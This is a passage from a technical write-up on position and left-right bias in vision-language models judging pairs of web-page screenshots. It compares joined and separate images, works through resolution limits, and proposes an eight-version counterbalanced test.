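### Why the two benchmarks differ so much

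GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 are newer than the *WebDevJudge* judges, but their consistency on WiserUI-Bench is only about 40%. Being newer than GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet therefore cannot be the main reason the *WebDevJudge* judges are more consistent.

The size of the differences between the two screenshots probably matters. Jeon and colleagues recorded changes to only 1.5 types of interface element per pair on average, whereas two salon pages built from scratch by different models will usually differ in layout, colours, text and features at once. WiserUI-Bench allows a limited check, because the researchers grouped its pairs by what changed. From the two reported accuracies, GPT-4o's consistency works out at 32% on the 49 pairs that changed only the containers and layout, and 45% on the 72 pairs that mixed several kinds of change. For o1 the figures are 10% and 21%. Consistency seems to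 improve with broader changes, but it is still far below 83% on these pairs.

The benchmarks also test different judgments. The WiserUI judge predicts which page led more users to act, which even an expert can find hard to tell from a picture. The *WebDevJudge* judge decides which page better meets a request, and a missing feature can settle that. Only *WebDevJudge* allows ties, which can raise consistency, but nobody can tell by how much without the number of double ties.

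Source code may be the most important difference. DeepSeek-V3 received code but no screenshots and was still about as consistent as GPT-4.1, which received both, so code alone is enough for high consistency on these pairs. The other two judges might have been just as consistent without code, because the pages might have differed clearly enough in the screenshots.

Evidence from graphic design suggests that low consistency is not limited to A/B tests. *TASTE* (2026) compares six open models' verdicts on AI-generated designs with the majority view of human designers. When the researchers flipped the order of the images, the models picked the same position again on 44% (Gemma 3 27B) to 87% (Kimi-VL) of pairs. They therefore chose the same design in both orders on 13% to 56% of pairs, which is much closer to the consistency in WiserUI-Bench than in *WebDevJudge*.

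Larger models were more consistent but hardly more accurate. Position decided 77.5% of verdicts for the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL and 46.3% for the 32-billion-parameter version, but their overall accuracy was 53.0% and 53.6%. The larger model kept its verdict on many more pairs when the images were swapped, but it agreed with the designers on only 56.7% of those pairs. The smaller model agreed with them on 63.0% of the pairs where it kept its verdict. The additional pairs on which the larger model was consistent may have been harder.

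Li and colleagues reported position bias only for their standard set-up, which includes code. Swapping the pages in their existing screenshot-only condition could show how much the code contributes, because the pairs, models and labels would stay the same. Without that result, a developer whose judge sees only two similar screenshots should expect results closer to the WiserUI figures than to the 83–90% from *WebDevJudge*.

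## Two screenshots joined into one image

A composite image shows the two pages side by side instead of as a first and a second picture. This nearly evens out the one-way attention between the pages. But both pages must share the resolution that a model allows for one image, so small text can become hard to read. Tests with photographs, diagrams and social media posts have given mixed results on whether models do better with joined or separate images, and none compared interfaces.

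### Building the composite

A script joins screenshots of two salon pages by scaling both, padding the shorter one until the heights match, leaving a gap between them and drawing a label above each.

*VisionQ* reduces each of its research images to at most 512 pixels on the longer side and puts the letter in a 64-pixel banner above it. It then reduces the composite to at most 1,024 pixels on the longer side. These limits would be too small for most interfaces. A page 1,440 pixels wide would shrink to 36% of its width, and its 14-pixel text to 5 pixels.

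Resizing screenshots to a fixed shape would also distort them. In *Investigating Spatial Attention Bias in Vision-Language Models*, Chaudhary, Goyal and colleagues (2025) resized photographs to 512 × 512 squares before joining them. The same step would reduce a 1,440 × 900 screenshot to 36% of its width but 57% of its height, making every button and letter look too narrow.

Without a gap between the two pages, some patches can contain parts of both. Claude's patches are 28 pixels wide, so if two 1,280-pixel-wide pages are placed side by side, the 46th column of patches would cover the last 20 pixels of the left page and the first 8 of the right. A gap as wide as one patch prevents this. *Benchmarking Multi-Image Understanding in Vision and Language Models* (Zhao, Zong and colleagues, 2024) instead marks the boundary with a red line, and fills the empty quarter of a four-part grid with white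 when there are only three images.

The judge also needs a way to name each design. In a composite, the script can draw a label onto each screenshot, or the prompt can refer to the left and right sides. *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity* (2026) uses the prompt, telling models that two images are "side by side (left and right)". As with separate images, if each letter always labels the same position, it is hard to tell whether the judge prefers the letter or the position.

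### What changes inside the model

Joining two screenshots into one image makes the vision encoder process them together rather than separately. Vision encoders usually have no causal mask, so patches from either screenshot can attend to patches from the other before the language model receives any input.

Joining the screenshots also changes the order of the visual tokens, which models usually list row by row, from left to right. Suppose the composite is 2,880 × 900 pixels and each token covers 32 × 32 pixels. Each of the 29 rows then has 45 tokens from the left page followed by 45 from the right, so the sequence alternates between the two pages.

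Under the language model's causal mask, a token on the left page can draw on every row of the right page above its own. A token on the right page can also draw on the left half of its own row. With R rows, the averages are:

Share of the right page available to a left-page token = (R − 1) / 2R

Share of the left page available to a right-page token = (R + 1) / 2R

For 29 rows, these shares are 48.3% and 51.7%, compared with 0% for the first page and 100% for the second when the images are separate. If one-way attention causes judges to favour the second of two separate images, joining the images should weaken that bias. This is still a prediction, and a judge could prefer one side for other reasons.

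A composite also has no marker for where the second page begins, so the model must find each design by its location. In *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026) studied how Qwen3-VL-8B finds things in a strip of panels, each containing a shape and a letter. They asked it questions such as "What is the letter inside the star?", then copied parts of its internal state into a second run with a different picture and question.

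Copying the state from certain middle layers made the model answer with a letter from the second picture, but from the location that had been correct in the first. The copied state therefore held a location, and the model read the letter afterwards. Copying the output of just 16 attention heads, the units that move information between tokens, had this effect in 85.9% of cases, compared with at most 0.1% for 16 randomly chosen heads.

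A judge asked about "page B" may find the page in a similar way before assessing it. But Gandikota and colleagues tested only whether the model could find and read a letter, so their results do not show how it forms a preference.

### Models that cut images into tiles

Some models, including the open InternVL models, cut a large image into square tiles and encode each tile separately, often adding a small version of the whole image. Patches in different tiles cannot attend to each other in the encoder, so the encoder combines information from the two screenshots only in the small version or in a tile that crosses the boundary between them.

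Tiles can also change how often the pages alternate in the token sequence. If the model lists all the tokens of one tile before those of the next, the sequence switches between pages once per row of tiles rather than once per row of patches. If there is only one row of tiles and the boundary between the pages falls between two tiles, the language model receives all of the left page's tokens before the right page's, much as it would with separate images. With an odd number of tile columns, the middle tile contains part of both pages.

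OpenAI counts image tokens in 512-pixel tiles for some older models, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Two 1,440 × 900 screenshots joined side by side without a gap make a 2,880 × 900 image, which is scaled down to 2,048 × 640 and divided into four columns and two rows of tiles. The screenshots meet exactly between the second and third columns. OpenAI's guide gives these rules only for counting tokens, so they may not reflect how the models encode the tiles.

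### How much text size the composite loses

Suppose both salon pages are 1,440 × 900 pixels and use 14-pixel text. Joined side by side, they are 2,880 pixels wide. If the only limit is 1,568 pixels on the longer edge, the composite shrinks to 1,568 / 2,880 = 54.4% of its original width, and the text shrinks to 14 × 0.544 = 7.6 pixels. Each page sent alone fits within the limit, so its text stays at 14 pixels.

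Real models may limit the longer edge, the number of patches or both. Ignoring rounding, the scale under each limit is:

Edge limit: scale = maximum edge / longer side of the image

Patch budget: scale = √(patch budget × area of one patch / area of the image)

The edge limit and the patch budget each give a scale for resizing the image. The smaller scale applies, unless it is above 1, in which case the image keeps its size. Joining two landscape pages side by side doubles the longer side, so an edge limit can halve the text size. It also doubles the area, so a patch budget can shrink the text to 1/√2, or about 71%, of its size when each page is sent alone.

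The current rules from Anthropic and OpenAI give these sizes for the 14-pixel text, before adding a gap or labels:

| Model and setting | Main limits | Page sent alone | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude models before 4.7 | 1,568-pixel edge, 1,568 patches | 13.5 px | 7.6 px |
| Claude 4.7 and later | 2,576-pixel edge, 4,784 patches | 14 px | 12.5 px |
| GPT-6 Astra, default | 65,535-pixel edge | 14 px | 14 px |
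| GPT-5.6, "high" detail | 2,048-pixel edge, 2,500 patches | 14 px | 10.0 px |
| GPT-4.1, "high" detail | 2,048-pixel edge, then 768-pixel shorter side | 11.9 px | 10.0 px |

The 7.6-pixel result is correct for older Claude models, but a page sent alone also shrinks slightly. Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* explains that the patch budget can apply even when both edges are within the limit. A 1,440 × 900 page needs 52 × 33 = 1,716 patches, which exceeds the budget, so these models reduce it to 1,389 × 868 pixels.

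GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 keep the joined image at full size by default, so a developer who selects "high" may get a smaller image than one who uses the default setting.

Google's *Media resolution* lists a default budget of about 1,120 tokens per image for Gemini 3 and 4 models. Two separate screenshots therefore get about 2,240 tokens, while a composite gets about 1,120 for both pages. The "ultra high" setting allows 2,240 tokens per image, which would give each page in a composite about as many tokens as a separate screenshot gets by default.

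Stacking the pages vertically can avoid some of the loss. Two 1,440 × 900 screenshots then make a 1,440 × 1,800 image, which Claude 4.7 and later models accept at full size. Earlier Claude models would reduce the text to about 9.5 pixels, compared with 7.6 when the pages are side by side. However, inside the language model, every token of the upper page would come before every token of the lower one, as with separate images.

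### Tall pages and pages of unequal height

Full-page captures change the calculation because height may be the main limit. Suppose salon page A is 1,440 × 3,000 pixels and page B is 1,440 × 6,000. If the script pads A with 3,000 pixels of blank space, the composite is 2,880 × 6,000. The 14-pixel text then has these sizes:

| Model and setting | Page A alone | Page B alone | Both pages in the composite |
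|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.7 and later | 12.0 px | 6.0 px | 6.0 px |
| GPT-6 Astra, "high" detail | 10.8 px | 7.6 px | 5.4 px |
| GPT-6 Astra, default | 14 px | 14 px | 14 px |

With Claude, joining the pages doesn't shrink B any further, because B's height already determines the scale, but it halves the size of A's text. If the pages are sent separately, A's text appears twice as large as B's, and the judge might prefer A for being more readable, although both pages use the same font size. The padded composite removes this advantage by making A harder to read.

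Scaling both pages to the same height would bring the problem back, because A's text would again be twice as large as B's. Scaling both pages by the same factor and padding the shorter one is safer. The prompt should identify the blank area as padding, or the judge may treat it as an unfinished part of the page.

How much joining shrinks the text also depends on the height of the pages. When a developer sends two 1,440 × 2,880 pages separately to Claude 4.7 or later, their text is 12.5 pixels, but joining them reduces it to 9.4. Once both pages are taller than about 5,100 pixels, joining them doesn't shrink the text any further, but it is already down to about 7 pixels.

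GPT-6 Astra's default setting does not shrink these pages, but OpenAI rejects any image that needs more than 30,000 patches. A composite 2,880 pixels wide reaches that limit at a height of about 10,600 pixels. A single page 1,440 pixels wide can be about twice as tall.

### Reordering the images in VisionQ

*VisionQ* tests how judges handle lettered composites, using 309 questions drawn from 109 computer-vision papers. Each question shows two to four outputs, such as depth maps, 3D shapes or edited photographs, that different methods produced from the same input. The judge must choose the best output on a named criterion, such as geometric accuracy. The correct answer is the winner claimed in the source paper, which is that paper's own method or a variant of it.

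The best of 21 judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro, matched the authors' claims on 68.6% of questions, compared with 32.2% expected by chance. Two people answered 126 of the questions without knowing who had developed each method. On the 88 that both were willing to decide, one matched the claims 62.5% of the time and the other 68.2%. The authors' claims therefore have some independent support, but they are not an objective measure of quality.

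To test the effect of order, the researchers rotated the images so that each one occupied every position once. Six judges answered all 1,029 resulting composites:

| Judge | Original order | Mean over all orders | Vote over orders | Same image in every order | Blank images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E4B | 45.6% | 44.4% | 36.9% | 20.4% | 29.8% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 53.7% | 54.1% | 47.6% | 41.1% | 30.1% |
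| Gemma-4-31B | 56.0% | 59.7% | 60.2% | 51.5% | 26.9% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 58.6% | 59.8% | 56.3% | 44.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.3-codex | 61.2% | 60.9% | 57.6% | 51.1% | 30.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 69.2% | 67.6% | 64.7% | 31.1% |

All columns except "Same image in every order" show accuracy. Averaging over the orders changed accuracy by only −1.6 to +3.7 percentage points, but the judges chose the same image in every order on 20.4% to 64.7% of questions.

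A judge guessing at random would choose the same image in every order 13.8% of the time. This is far below the 50% baseline for pairs because most questions have three or four options. Judging by the published averages, only about 60 of the 309 questions have two options and more than 160 have four, so the consistency figures cannot be compared with those for pairs of web pages.

#### Why voting did not help most judges

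The vote selected the image that a judge chose in the most orders and counted ties as wrong. Compared with the original order, voting lowered the scores of five of the six judges, most clearly for the two smallest Gemma models, and raised only the score of Gemma-4-31B.

Much of this happens because a tie earns nothing in the vote. If a judge picks the left image in both orders of a two-option question, each image gets one vote, and the judge earns half a point in the mean but nothing in the vote. On one four-option question, MiMo v2.5 chose the correct image once, one wrong image twice and another wrong image once, so its mean score was 25% and its vote was wrong. Voting only helps when the correct image gets more votes than any other, which often doesn't happen with an unstable judge.

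#### Instability and a lean towards the last option

A judge with no position bias would choose the last option in 30.0% of its answers. MiMo v2.5 chose it in 38.3%, GPT-5.3-codex in 38.6%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most consistent judge, in 36.3%. The three Gemma models, including Gemma-4-E4B, the least consistent judge, stayed close to 30.0%, so the researchers describe them as unstable rather than biased towards a position.

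This does not measure left-right preference, because the layout changes with the number of images. The last option is on the right when there are two or three images. When there are four, it is in the lower right of a grid, and the second option is also on the right.

An average near 30% can also hide biases that cancel out across questions. In a further test with 538 questions, the researchers moved every image by one position and left the letters in place. Gemma-4-E4B chose the same position again on 53.5% of questions and the same image on 36.8%. For the smaller Gemma-4-E2B, the figures were 73.8% and 16.5%.

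Removing the letters hardly changed these results. Gemma-4-E4B again stayed with the same position on 53.5% of questions, and Gemma-4-E2B on 78.4%. The letters therefore do not explain the effect in these two models.

The prompts for this larger set also included the caption of the original figure. Gemma-4-E4B chose the last option in 50.7% of its answers, although that option was correct only 38.8% of the time. It had not favored the last option on the 309 questions, so the change of questions or prompt may have caused the bias. On a different type of graphics processor, the same model gave the same answer on only 421 of the 538 questions and chose the last option 42.9% of the time. Some changes in answers between orders may therefore have little to do with order.

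Mirroring each image in place is another way to test how easily answers change. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the same image after mirroring on 89.0% of questions, GPT-5.3-codex on 79.3% and Gemma-4-31B on 71.5%. All three were less consistent across the rotations, but the rotation test requires up to four answers to agree, while the mirror test requires only two.

#### What the blank images rule out

A judge might score well without comparing the images, for example by using clues in the question. To check this, the researchers replaced the images with white tiles or with a composite from another question. All six judges' accuracy fell to between 26.9% and 33.0%, close to chance. Their normal scores therefore depend on the images, even though their answers change with the order.

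The named criterion mattered much less. The judges lost only 1.6 to 8.7 points when they were asked "Which output is better overall?" instead. A developer who asks which salon page is easier to read may get an answer about which looks better in general.

### Direct tests of joined and separate images

The most useful comparisons test the same model on the same questions in both formats. *RealBench* (Zhao, Lu et al., 2025) does this with posts from the Chinese social media platform Xiaohongshu, which contain 7.4 images on average. The models had to match images to text, put them in order, extract written information and reason about it.

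| Model | Separate images | One joined image |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 40.7 | 35.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 35.5 | 27.9 |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 46.9 | 14.1 |
| MiniCPM-V-2.6 | 34.1 | 27.3 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 12.5 | 12.3 |
| InternVL-2.0-26B | 9.3 | 25.4 |

These averages combine accuracy with a score for how closely written answers match the expected wording. (The paper's table swaps the joined-image averages of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen-VL-Max; the figures above are corrected using their individual task scores.) All four closed models tested in both formats did worse with joined images. Of seven open models, four did better and three did worse.

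The researchers suggest that the closed models had seen few composites in training. GPT-4o's results also suggest a loss of detail. Its score for extracting text fell from 67.9 to 48.9 on the easier questions, but its accuracy in matching images to text rose from 65.3% to 71.8%. If unfamiliarity with composites were the only problem, both scores should have fallen. When several images share one image's resolution, small text is more likely to become unclear than larger features. Two salon pages would lose less detail than seven social media images, but a judge reading their prices could have the same problem.

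Earlier tests also mostly favoured separate images. Zhao, Zong and colleagues joined images for questions about 3D scenes, counting objects and following a chain of written instructions. Most models did worse, but the LLaVA models improved. These had been trained on only one image at a time, so a composite was closer to their training data. *VipAct* (2024) found that GPT-4o and LLaVA-OneVision-7B both did worse on visual perception tasks when the images were joined with margins between them.

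The benefit of separate images may depend on where they appear in the prompt. *ReMI* (2024) tested Gemini 1.5 on reasoning tasks. Compared with one joined image, separate images reduced errors by 19.8% on tasks that placed the images among the parts of the question that referred to them, and by 4.9% on the other tasks. These reductions are relative, so an error rate of 50% with joined images would fall to about 40% in the first group and 48% in the second. A prompt that shows two screenshots and then asks one question is closer to the second group.

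*Benchmarking Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning with Explicit Visual Dependency* (2025) found the opposite. Most models did better with a single image, by 42.3% on average. Qwen-VL-Max improved by 21.3%, although a model of the same name lost more than two-thirds of its score in *RealBench*. LLaVA-Interleave-7B, which specialises in multiple images, did 17.6% worse. But the single image also contained the text of the problem, so the experiment changed more than the number of images.

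Poor formatting can also put separate images at a disadvantage. *Towards Open-ended Visual Quality Comparison* (2024), a paper on comparing photo quality, warns that models may confuse images placed one after another with no text between them, so it introduces each with words such as "The first image:". A fair test should therefore label separate images as clearly as those in a composite.

*MJ-Bench* (2024), a benchmark for judges of generated images, has some models score each image alone and others compare two images at once. Any difference in their results could therefore come from the models as well as the format.

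None of these direct tests compares interface designs. They mostly use questions with one correct answer, so they measure how well models read joined images but not whether joining reduces position bias in a verdict. Many of the tested models are old, and current models that accept larger images should lose less detail. The interface results from Yang and colleagues and from Peng and colleagues may not apply to joined images either, because both teams sent the screenshots separately.

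A developer can test the effect of the composite format by giving the same judge the same pairs in three conditions: separate screenshots at full size, separate screenshots reduced to their size in the composite, and the composite itself. If the labels and the rest of the prompt match as closely as possible, a difference between the first two conditions would come from the loss of detail, and a difference between the last two would come from joining the pages. The judge should see every pair in both orders in all three conditions.

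## Left-right preference in side-by-side images

A judge has a left-right preference if it picks the page on one side of a composite too often, whatever the two pages look like. A judge might describe the left page first, write more about it, or notice its details more reliably. These tendencies are easy to mistake for a left-right preference, but a judge could have all of them and still choose each side half of the time.

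### Which side a model describes first

Chaudhary and colleagues joined 50 pairs of object photographs side by side and added a flipped version of each pair, making 100 composites. Without the flips, a striking object that was always on the left could have produced a false left bias. They prompted two models with "Describe the image" and checked by hand which photograph each reply described first. Qwen2.5-VL-7B and AIN, a model fine-tuned on Arabic, each started with the left one in 97% of cases.

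That is good evidence of a habit, but only in these two models. The paper's conclusion applies the 97% to vision-language models in general, although the other models received only prompts that specified which direction to follow.

The habit may also be harmless, because a description of two pictures has to start with one of them, and always starting on the left is a reasonable convention. But it could affect the verdict of a judge that explains its reasoning first, because a language model's later words depend on its earlier ones. Chaudhary and colleagues did not test this, since they never asked a model which image was better.

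### What the length measure compares

The second experiment used seven models and two prompts. One asked for a description from left to right, and the other asked for the reverse. For each composite, the researchers calculated:

Length difference = characters in the left-to-right reply − characters in the right-to-left reply

A difference above +60 characters (about ten English words) counted as a strong left bias, and one below −60 as a strong right bias. Anything in between counted as balanced.

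This measure compares the total lengths of the two replies, not the amount of text about each page. Suppose a model's left-to-right reply contains 300 characters about the left page and 500 about the right, while its right-to-left reply contains 200 about the left and 400 about the right. The totals are 800 and 600, so the difference is +200 and the pair counts as left-biased, even though both replies contain more text about the right page.

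Chaudhary and colleagues then repeated the experiment with ten screenshots of desktop interfaces, including a Gmail inbox, the YouTube home page and a LinkedIn feed. They joined every possible pair, which gave 45 composites. The last column of the table comes from a prompt that asked the model to describe each image separately in JSON.

| Model | Photographs, average difference | Interfaces, left-to-right longer | Interfaces, right-to-left longer | Interfaces, average difference | Interfaces, average with JSON |
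|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-8B | +472.8 | 42% | 31% | +30.7 | −17.4 |
| InternVL3-8B | +393.5 | 60% | 33% | +114.6 | −75.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | +54.3 | 36% | 34% | −7.6 | not reported |
| GPT-5 Nano | +3.3 | 24% | 67% | −179.7 | +11.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | +43.0 | 43% | 52% | −33.9 | −115.9 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | +14.0 | 44% | 23% | +45.7 | +41.0 |

(The percentages count only differences of more than 60 characters.)

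All six models had a positive average on photographs, but three had a negative one on interfaces. Among those three, GPT-5 Nano changed most. For 67% of the composites, its right-to-left reply was more than 60 characters longer than its left-to-right reply, which was counted as favouring the right. With the JSON prompt, this lean disappeared, and InternVL3-8B's average changed from positive to negative. These changes suggest that the leans are not fixed preferences for one side, since those should not depend on the answer format.

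Some of these differences may be random. The models sampled their words at a temperature of 0.5, so two replies to the same prompt would differ in length, and the 60-character threshold is a small share of a long description. Gemini 2.0 Flash stayed within the threshold on 47% of the photographs but only 5% of the interfaces, where its differences ranged from −1,651 to +1,504 characters. Running each prompt twice would have shown how often random variation alone exceeds the threshold.

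The researchers also did not repeat the interface pairs with the sides swapped. If a script joined the screenshots in the order of a list, the first one would be on the left in all nine of its pairs and the last one always on the right. If one of them was a crowded page that attracts long descriptions, the extra length could then be mistaken for an effect of its side. Qwen2.5-VL-7B also usually started on the left even when told to go from right to left, so for that model the measure often compares two replies written in the same order.

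Counting the words a judge writes about each page would measure attention better, but it still would not predict the winner. A judge might write more about a salon page because it has more faults.

### Whether a model notices one side better

Zhu, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *From Bias to Balance*, tested whether models find the same picture equally well in different parts of a composite. They placed each of 10,000 captioned pictures in a 3 × 3 grid with eight unrelated pictures. The model had to answer "Yes" or "No" to whether any picture in the grid matched the caption. The researchers asked the same question with the matching picture in each of the nine positions.

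Averaging the published results by column gives these accuracies for four of the models:

| Model | Left column | Middle column | Right column |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 84.4% | 83.5% | 78.2% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 8B | 60.9% | 70.4% | 63.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 83.3% | 81.4% | 82.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 82.4% | 81.7% | 81.7% |

The models did not all do better with images on the left. Gemma 3 recognised the key picture about six percentage points more often on the left than on the right, while the two Qwen models showed a difference of less than one point. LLaVA-NeXT did slightly better on the right, but vertical position affected it far more. It was correct 72.5% of the time in the top row and 58.7% in the bottom row.

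Even Gemma 3's gap does not predict which page would win a comparison. A judge that misses more on the right may overlook a clear booking button there, which would hurt the right-hand page, or just as easily a misaligned form, which would help it.

### Which side wins

A left-right preference can be detected only from a judge's verdicts. *EditReward* (2025), a paper on scoring edited images, includes a small test for this preference with Gemini 2.0 Flash. The model was right on 55.28% of pairs when the better image was on the left and 50.16% when it was on the right. If the model always picked a winner, it chose the left image in 52.6% of its verdicts (50% plus half the gap), a slight lean. The gap of about five points is much smaller than the 56-point gap in GPT-5's accuracy between the two orders when interface screenshots were shown as separate images.

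However, the left image was also called image A and the right image B, so the model may have preferred the letter, or whichever image came first, rather than the left side. The result also comes from an older model judging edited images, so it is weak evidence of how a current judge would treat two joined web pages.

### Possible causes

Chaudhary and colleagues considered several explanations for the left-first habit. Each could also apply to verdicts, but the evidence for most is indirect.

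#### Reading direction

AIN, a model fine-tuned on Arabic, started on the left exactly as often as Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Training mostly on English, which runs from left to right, might lead a model to process images in the same direction, but fine-tuning on Arabic, which runs from right to left, was not enough to reverse this preference.

This does not fully rule out reading direction as a cause. AIN's developers adapted an existing model, which may already have had the preference, and Chaudhary and colleagues report the prompt in English. They acknowledge that a model trained from the start on right-to-left languages would be a better test.

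#### Annotation habits

People write many of the image descriptions that models learn from, and they may tend to begin on the left. Chaudhary and colleagues checked the annotator instructions for two large datasets, PixMo and Visual Genome, and found that neither specifies a left-to-right order. PixMo's instructions call for the most noticeable objects first, and Visual Genome's emphasise prominent elements.

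But annotators can start on the left out of habit, without being told to. The researchers did not count how often the descriptions begin on the left, which would test this directly.

Verdicts may be influenced more by how research papers arrange comparison figures. *VisionQ* notes that papers often put the authors' own method in the last column. A model trained on many such figures could learn to associate the rightmost position with the better result. This would be consistent with the tendency of some *VisionQ* judges to favour the last option, but nobody has tested the connection.

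#### Position encoding

Many language models encode token positions with rotary position embedding, which makes the attention between two tokens depend on the distance between them. When the question comes after the image, the last image tokens are closest to it, so they might influence the answer more.

Zhu and colleagues found that accuracy did not rise steadily towards the bottom right of the grid, as it should have if distance explained the results. LLaVA-NeXT did best in the top row, far from the question. They then gave every image token the same position number, without retraining the models. The variance of LLaVA-NeXT's accuracy across the nine positions fell from 54.9 to 0.02, and Gemma 3's from 8.75 to 1.49. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's rose slightly, from 1.74 to 2.06.

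This result suggests that position encoding matters in some models, but every grid contained the key picture, so the correct answer was always "Yes". LLaVA-NeXT's average accuracy rose from 65% to 96%, which could mean that it recognised the pictures better or that it said "Yes" to almost everything. Testing grids without a matching picture would show which. The original differences between positions are more reliable evidence, because a general tendency to answer "Yes" should not depend on where the key picture is.

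In a later version of the paper, Zhu and colleagues instead blame one-way attention between image tokens. Their new correction adds some of the image's average content to every token:

New token = v + λ (1 − cos(v, g)) g

Here v is the original token, g is the average of all image tokens, and λ limits how much the model adds. The model adds the most to tokens that differ most from the average. The variance fell from 0.95 to 0.12 for Qwen2.5-VL-72B but rose from 0.25 to 0.31 for the 32-billion-parameter version. The corrected models also received extra training, which may account for part of the change.

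One-way attention is a weak explanation for a left-right preference. When two pages share one image and the model processes it row by row, tokens from each page can attend to about half of the other page on average. The top and bottom of the image differ much more in how much they can attend to, so any effect should mostly run from top to bottom.

#### The vision encoder

The bias could also arise earlier, in the vision encoder. Zhu and colleagues tested this in two ways. First, they covered small regions of the grid with white, one at a time, and measured how much the model's answer changed. The regions that affected the answer most were those containing the key picture, wherever it was placed. Second, they pasted single pictures onto a white background at each position and compared the encoder's features with the caption. The similarity hardly varied with position.

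The researchers conclude that the encoder does not cause the bias. The second test supports this better than the first, because covering a region affects the whole model's output and not just the encoder. But the second test removed the other eight pictures, so it can't show whether the encoder treats two neighbouring pages equally.

An encoder also needs some asymmetry to tell left from right. Yamamoto, Noguchi and Tanizawa (2026) studied this in very small models in *Left-Right Symmetry Breaking in CLIP-style Vision-Language Models*. CLIP trains an image encoder and a text encoder to match pictures with their captions. The pictures in the study were single rows of ten pixels containing one or two objects, with captions such as "17 is on the left of 19".

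In these models, each token is the sum of a content part e and a position part p. The main part of the attention score from token i to token j then splits into four terms, where W is a set of learned weights:

(eᵢ + pᵢ) W (eⱼ + pⱼ) = eᵢWeⱼ + eᵢWpⱼ + pᵢWeⱼ + pᵢWpⱼ

The second term, eᵢWpⱼ, depends on where token j is but not on what it shows. In the trained models, it rose or fell steadily from one side of the picture to the other. One attention head therefore attended mostly to the right-hand object, whichever object that was, while the other three attended more to the left. Without this term, the model still recognised the objects, but its accuracy in telling which was on the left dropped to about 50%, the same as guessing.

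A judge that refers to "the page on the left" probably depends on some asymmetry of this kind, but it can use the asymmetry to locate a page without favouring it. Yamamoto and colleagues found the same mechanism in 4 × 4 pictures and in a small model that generates text, but they leave open whether large models trained on natural images use it.

### Separating side, label and order of mention

A typical composite has page A on the left and page B on the right, and the prompt mentions A first. The left page may therefore benefit from its position, its label, and being mentioned first. A developer has to establish that the judge prefers the side itself before looking for the cause of a left-right preference.

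A model can favour an option because of its letter, regardless of its position. In *Benchmarking and Mitigating MCQA Selection Bias of Large Vision-Language Models*, Atabuzzaman, Asgarov and Thomas (2025) asked models to choose which of four texts best described a photograph, listing the options as A, B, C, D and then as D, C, B, A. On the hardest questions, LLaVA-v1.5-13B chose "A" almost three times as often as it should have, whether "A" came first or last. InternVL2.5-8B favoured "A" only moderately. Qwen2.5-VL-3B showed both letter and position effects. It slightly favoured "A" on easy questions, but on hard ones it chose "D" too often when that option came first.

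These biases were weak when the options clearly differed and grew as the descriptions became more alike. Two versions of a salon page that differ only in a button would be closer to the hard questions, although the options here were texts, not images.

The order of the options in a prompt can also change answers when the image stays the same. Zhang (2026), in *Option Order and Labels in Jev-Style Visual Decisions*, tested seven vision-language models by reading their choice directly, without having them write an answer. Reversing the options changed 30–45% of answers on MMMU, a benchmark of college-level questions, and 3.5–36% on the other datasets.

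#### Why an ordinary swap is not enough

Swapping only the pages cannot separate these effects, because page X moves from left to right but also changes from A to B and from first to second in the prompt. Varying the three factors independently does separate them, and gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 versions of each pair. The last three columns show which page three extreme judges would choose: one that always picks the left page, one that always picks the page labelled A, and one that always picks the page the prompt mentions first.

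| Version | Left page | Right page | Mentioned first | Left judge | Letter A judge | First mention judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X, labelled A | Y, labelled B | A | X | X | X |
| 2 | X, labelled A | Y, labelled B | B | X | X | Y |
| 3 | X, labelled B | Y, labelled A | A | X | Y | Y |
| 4 | X, labelled B | Y, labelled A | B | X | Y | X |
| 5 | Y, labelled A | X, labelled B | A | Y | Y | Y |
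| 6 | Y, labelled A | X, labelled B | B | Y | Y | X |
| 7 | Y, labelled B | X, labelled A | A | Y | X | X |
| 8 | Y, labelled B | X, labelled A | B | Y | X | Y |

An ordinary swap uses only versions 1 and 5. All three judges pick X in version 1 and Y in version 5, so the developer cannot tell them apart. Adding version 3 identifies the left judge, because only that judge picks X there, and adding version 2 distinguishes the other two.

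The prompt for version 3 could read: "Page A is on the right and page B is on the left. Which page better meets the request? Answer with its letter." Ending with "A or B?" would mention the letters a second time, so their order there would have to change too. The letters drawn above the screenshots must match the prompt in every version.

#### Calculating the three effects

Across the eight versions, each page is on the left four times, is labelled A four times and comes first in the prompt four times, so any difference in quality between the pages cancels out. The developer can calculate the share of verdicts for the left page, the page labelled A and the page mentioned first. With an unbiased judge, each share would be 50%.

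Suppose being on the left raises a page's chance of winning by 10 percentage points, while being labelled A lowers it by 10. In an ordinary swap, the left page is always A, so the two effects cancel, the left page wins 50% of the time, and the judge looks unbiased. In the eight-version test, the left page wins 60% of verdicts and the page labelled A wins 40%, so both biases are visible.

*Where the Image Sits* (2026) tests questions about images with the image before and after the text, under both the original answer letters and reassigned ones. Moving the image changed 27.6% of the Qwen models' answers under the original letters and 29.1% under the reassigned ones. For the other models, the figures were 58.9% and 57.2%. The letters hardly altered the effect of moving the image, so they could not have caused it. The same comparison would work for two pages joined side by side. If a judge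 picks the left page about as often when it is labeled B as when it is labeled A, the preference is for the side rather than the letter.

At eight calls per pair, 100 pairs take 800 calls, but a developer needs to run the full test only on a sample. If the three effects add together, versions 1, 3, 6 and 8 are enough. In these four, page X is on the left twice, is labelled A twice and comes first twice, and no two of these factors always change together. The full set of eight is safer when one effect may depend on another, for example if the judge favours the page labelled A only when that page is on the left.

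## Comparing designs with a reference image

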